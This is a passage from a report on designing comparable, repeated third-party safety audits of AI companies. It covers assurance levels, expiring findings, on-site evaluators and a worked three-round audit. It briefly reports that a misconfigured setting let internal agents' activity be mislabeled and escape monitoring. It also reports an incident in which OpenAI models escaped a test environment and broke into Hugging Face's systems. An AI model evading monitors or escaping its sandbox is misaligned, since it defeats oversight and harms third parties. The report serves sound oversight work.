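| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Whether one product's dangerous abilities or basic safeguards changed |
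| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Internal records, samples of test logs and staff interviews | Whether practice moved closer to policy in the areas sampled |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system or decision, with continuous monitoring | When practice changed, including most changes the company tried to hide |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also hardware checks and unannounced inspections of facilities | Whether the trend holds up even if the company is trying to deceive auditors |

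In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only level 1 achievable immediately. They thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026 with enough investment, and were unsure whether the higher levels could be ready in 2027. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Moving up a level between rounds can make a company look worse because the auditor sees more records. Suppose an auditor finds three faults at level 1 and, a year later, nine at level 2. To make the rounds comparable, the auditor can first reach a conclusion from the kinds of evidence available the year before, then open the additional records. If the auditor finds two faults in the first step, the comparable count fell from three to two, and the other seven may already have been there the year before.

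Brundage and colleagues also argue that audit findings should expire when the conditions behind them change. Each finding would name the model version, safety settings and form of release it covers. If the company relaxed a filter or gave the model a new tool, the finding would lapse or be downgraded until someone reviewed it. They propose checking slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring the fastest-changing systems automatically.

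Having audit findings expire when a system changes would stop readers from treating a January result as evidence about a different product in November. It would also show which months an audit didn't cover. But it is hard to decide which changes matter, because developers update their systems often and, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, there is no agreed threshold. If every small update cancels a finding, auditors will spend their time renewing old findings. If the company decides what counts as a major change, it can keep a favourable finding for too long.

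### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock and colleagues propose a more permanent arrangement, in which outside evaluators work in a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. In one of two early trials they describe, a METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The tester found that changing a single setting caused agents' activity to be mislabeled, which made anyone much less likely to monitor that activity.

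The second trial followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI for six days instead of the planned two. They used about $400,000 worth of AI computing to help analyse the records. They could not question the model involved.

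A second visit could show whether Anthropic's repair still works and whether agents can get around the monitor in a similar way. A count of new faults would be harder to interpret. Evaluators who know a company's systems will find problems faster, so the count may rise even while security improves. They could separate the effect of their experience from changes in security by repeating the same attacks each time and spending a fixed number of hours looking for new ones.

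Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Where this isn't possible, they suggest regular visits, plus extra ones after major changes or incidents. Continuous access would let evaluators see how a company behaves between formal rounds, but readers can compare the quarterly reports only if part of each assessment stays the same.

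One objection is that few organisations can do this work, and their staff would have less time for other evaluations. Developers also have to provide equipment, supervision and interviews. Charnock and colleagues expect the value of finding serious weaknesses to substantially outweigh these burdens, which is plausible but hard to establish from two short trials.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. Evaluators who work on site may overhear trade secrets or later join a competitor. Company-owned laptops, checks on what leaves the building and waiting periods before evaluators can join a competitor would reduce the risk. Developers may also worry about lawsuits, because a court can order the release of an evaluator's report, as happened to the bank Capital One after a data breach. A company that volunteers for an audit therefore takes on a legal risk that rivals avoid by not volunteering.

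Evaluators who spend months with a developer's staff may also become reluctant to criticise them, especially if they want more work. Charnock and colleagues suggest replacing evaluators periodically, requiring them to disclose conflicts of interest and giving them final control over their reports. But replacing evaluators changes the measuring instrument, so the outgoing and incoming evaluators should independently assess the same quarter as a bridge round.

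Charnock and colleagues discuss, as one option, letting the developer block publication of the findings while still disclosing that the assessment took place. This might persuade more companies to take part, but it would make any trend unreliable, because developers would be most likely to block the worst results.

### Keeping questions the same and keeping them useful

An unchanged set of indicators eventually stops covering the most important risks. A safety audit designed for chatbots, for example, might have no questions about AI agents that work inside the developer's own systems. But if the auditor replaces too many indicators, successive audits can no longer be compared. American state tests show how often comparability can be lost. Only 64 per cent of the two-year comparisons that reardon and colleagues examined had unchanged scales and passing scores. For 2013 to 2015, when many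 states adopted new tests, the share was 17 per cent.

NAEP deals with the conflict by running two series. According to the National Assessment Governing Board's *The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) Long-Term Trend Symposium* (2017), the long-term series began in the early 1970s, and the main series, which has different content, began in the early 1990s. The long-term reading test kept essentially the same passages and questions from 1984 until it was revised in 2004. It is still in use. In *Long-Term NAEP Shows Growth for 9-Year-Olds, More Disappointment for Teens*, Mahnken (2026) reported a 4-point rise among 9-year-olds since 2022.

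Two full series would be expensive for an AI auditor, but one audit can include a fixed core of indicators and a smaller set of new ones. The auditor should report the two sets separately, because changing the new indicators would change a combined score. Zwick and colleagues recommended using new questions for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. Under that rule, an indicator introduced in round two could first contribute to the trend in round three.

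### A three-round audit of one developer

The following design combines these methods in three annual audits at assurance level 2. An outside body chooses and pays the auditor, and a second team rechecks part of the work.

| Treatment | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 40 core indicators, with their order, scoring rules and accepted evidence; the developer's promises as worded in round one; the level of access; the number of attempts per test request |
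| Renewed | 20 indicators on new risks; an additional set of harder test requests |
| Hidden | The unused sets of 1,000 requests; the accounts that testers use; the dates of spot checks; the ten core indicators that the second team will check |
| Published in advance | All the indicators for the coming round; the method for calculating change; the margin of error; the treatment of missing evidence; the dates of the reports |

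In round one, the auditor scores the 60 indicators, runs set A and stores all the evidence. The developer agrees to keep the tested model available until the audit ends. It also gives up any right to block a report, but it can correct factual errors and ask the auditor to remove sensitive details.

In round two, the auditor repeats the core indicators, runs sets A and B on the new model, and replaces some of the 20 newer indicators. Scorers also regrade a sample of the round-one evidence without seeing the original grades, to check whether their grading has become stricter. If the auditor has to change a core indicator, it scores both versions.

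Round three uses the last unseen set, C, and provides the first trend for indicators introduced in round two. It also helps distinguish continuing progress from a single jump. A company may gain many points in its second audit because it has learned what evidence to provide, but it can't gain those points again in the third for the same reason.

Before the first round, the auditor should calculate the margin of error for a change between rounds, and the published plan should treat any smaller change as inconclusive. If two scorers disagree on 10.6 per cent of the core indicators, as they did in the 2025 transparency index, the margin is about four indicators out of 40.

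Suppose the three rounds produce these results:

| Measure | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core indicators met, of 40 | 22 | 29 | 30 |
| Original promises kept, of 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Unseen harmful requests blocked | 90% | 92% | 95% |

The core indicators may have jumped in round two because the developer learned how to document its work, and the back-checks could show whether its practices had also changed. The share of unseen requests blocked rose by 5 percentage points over the three rounds, twice the margin of error, so the safeguards probably improved against that kind of request. However, the developer kept two fewer of its original promises. The auditor should publish the three results separately, because in an average the better safeguards would offset the broken promises.
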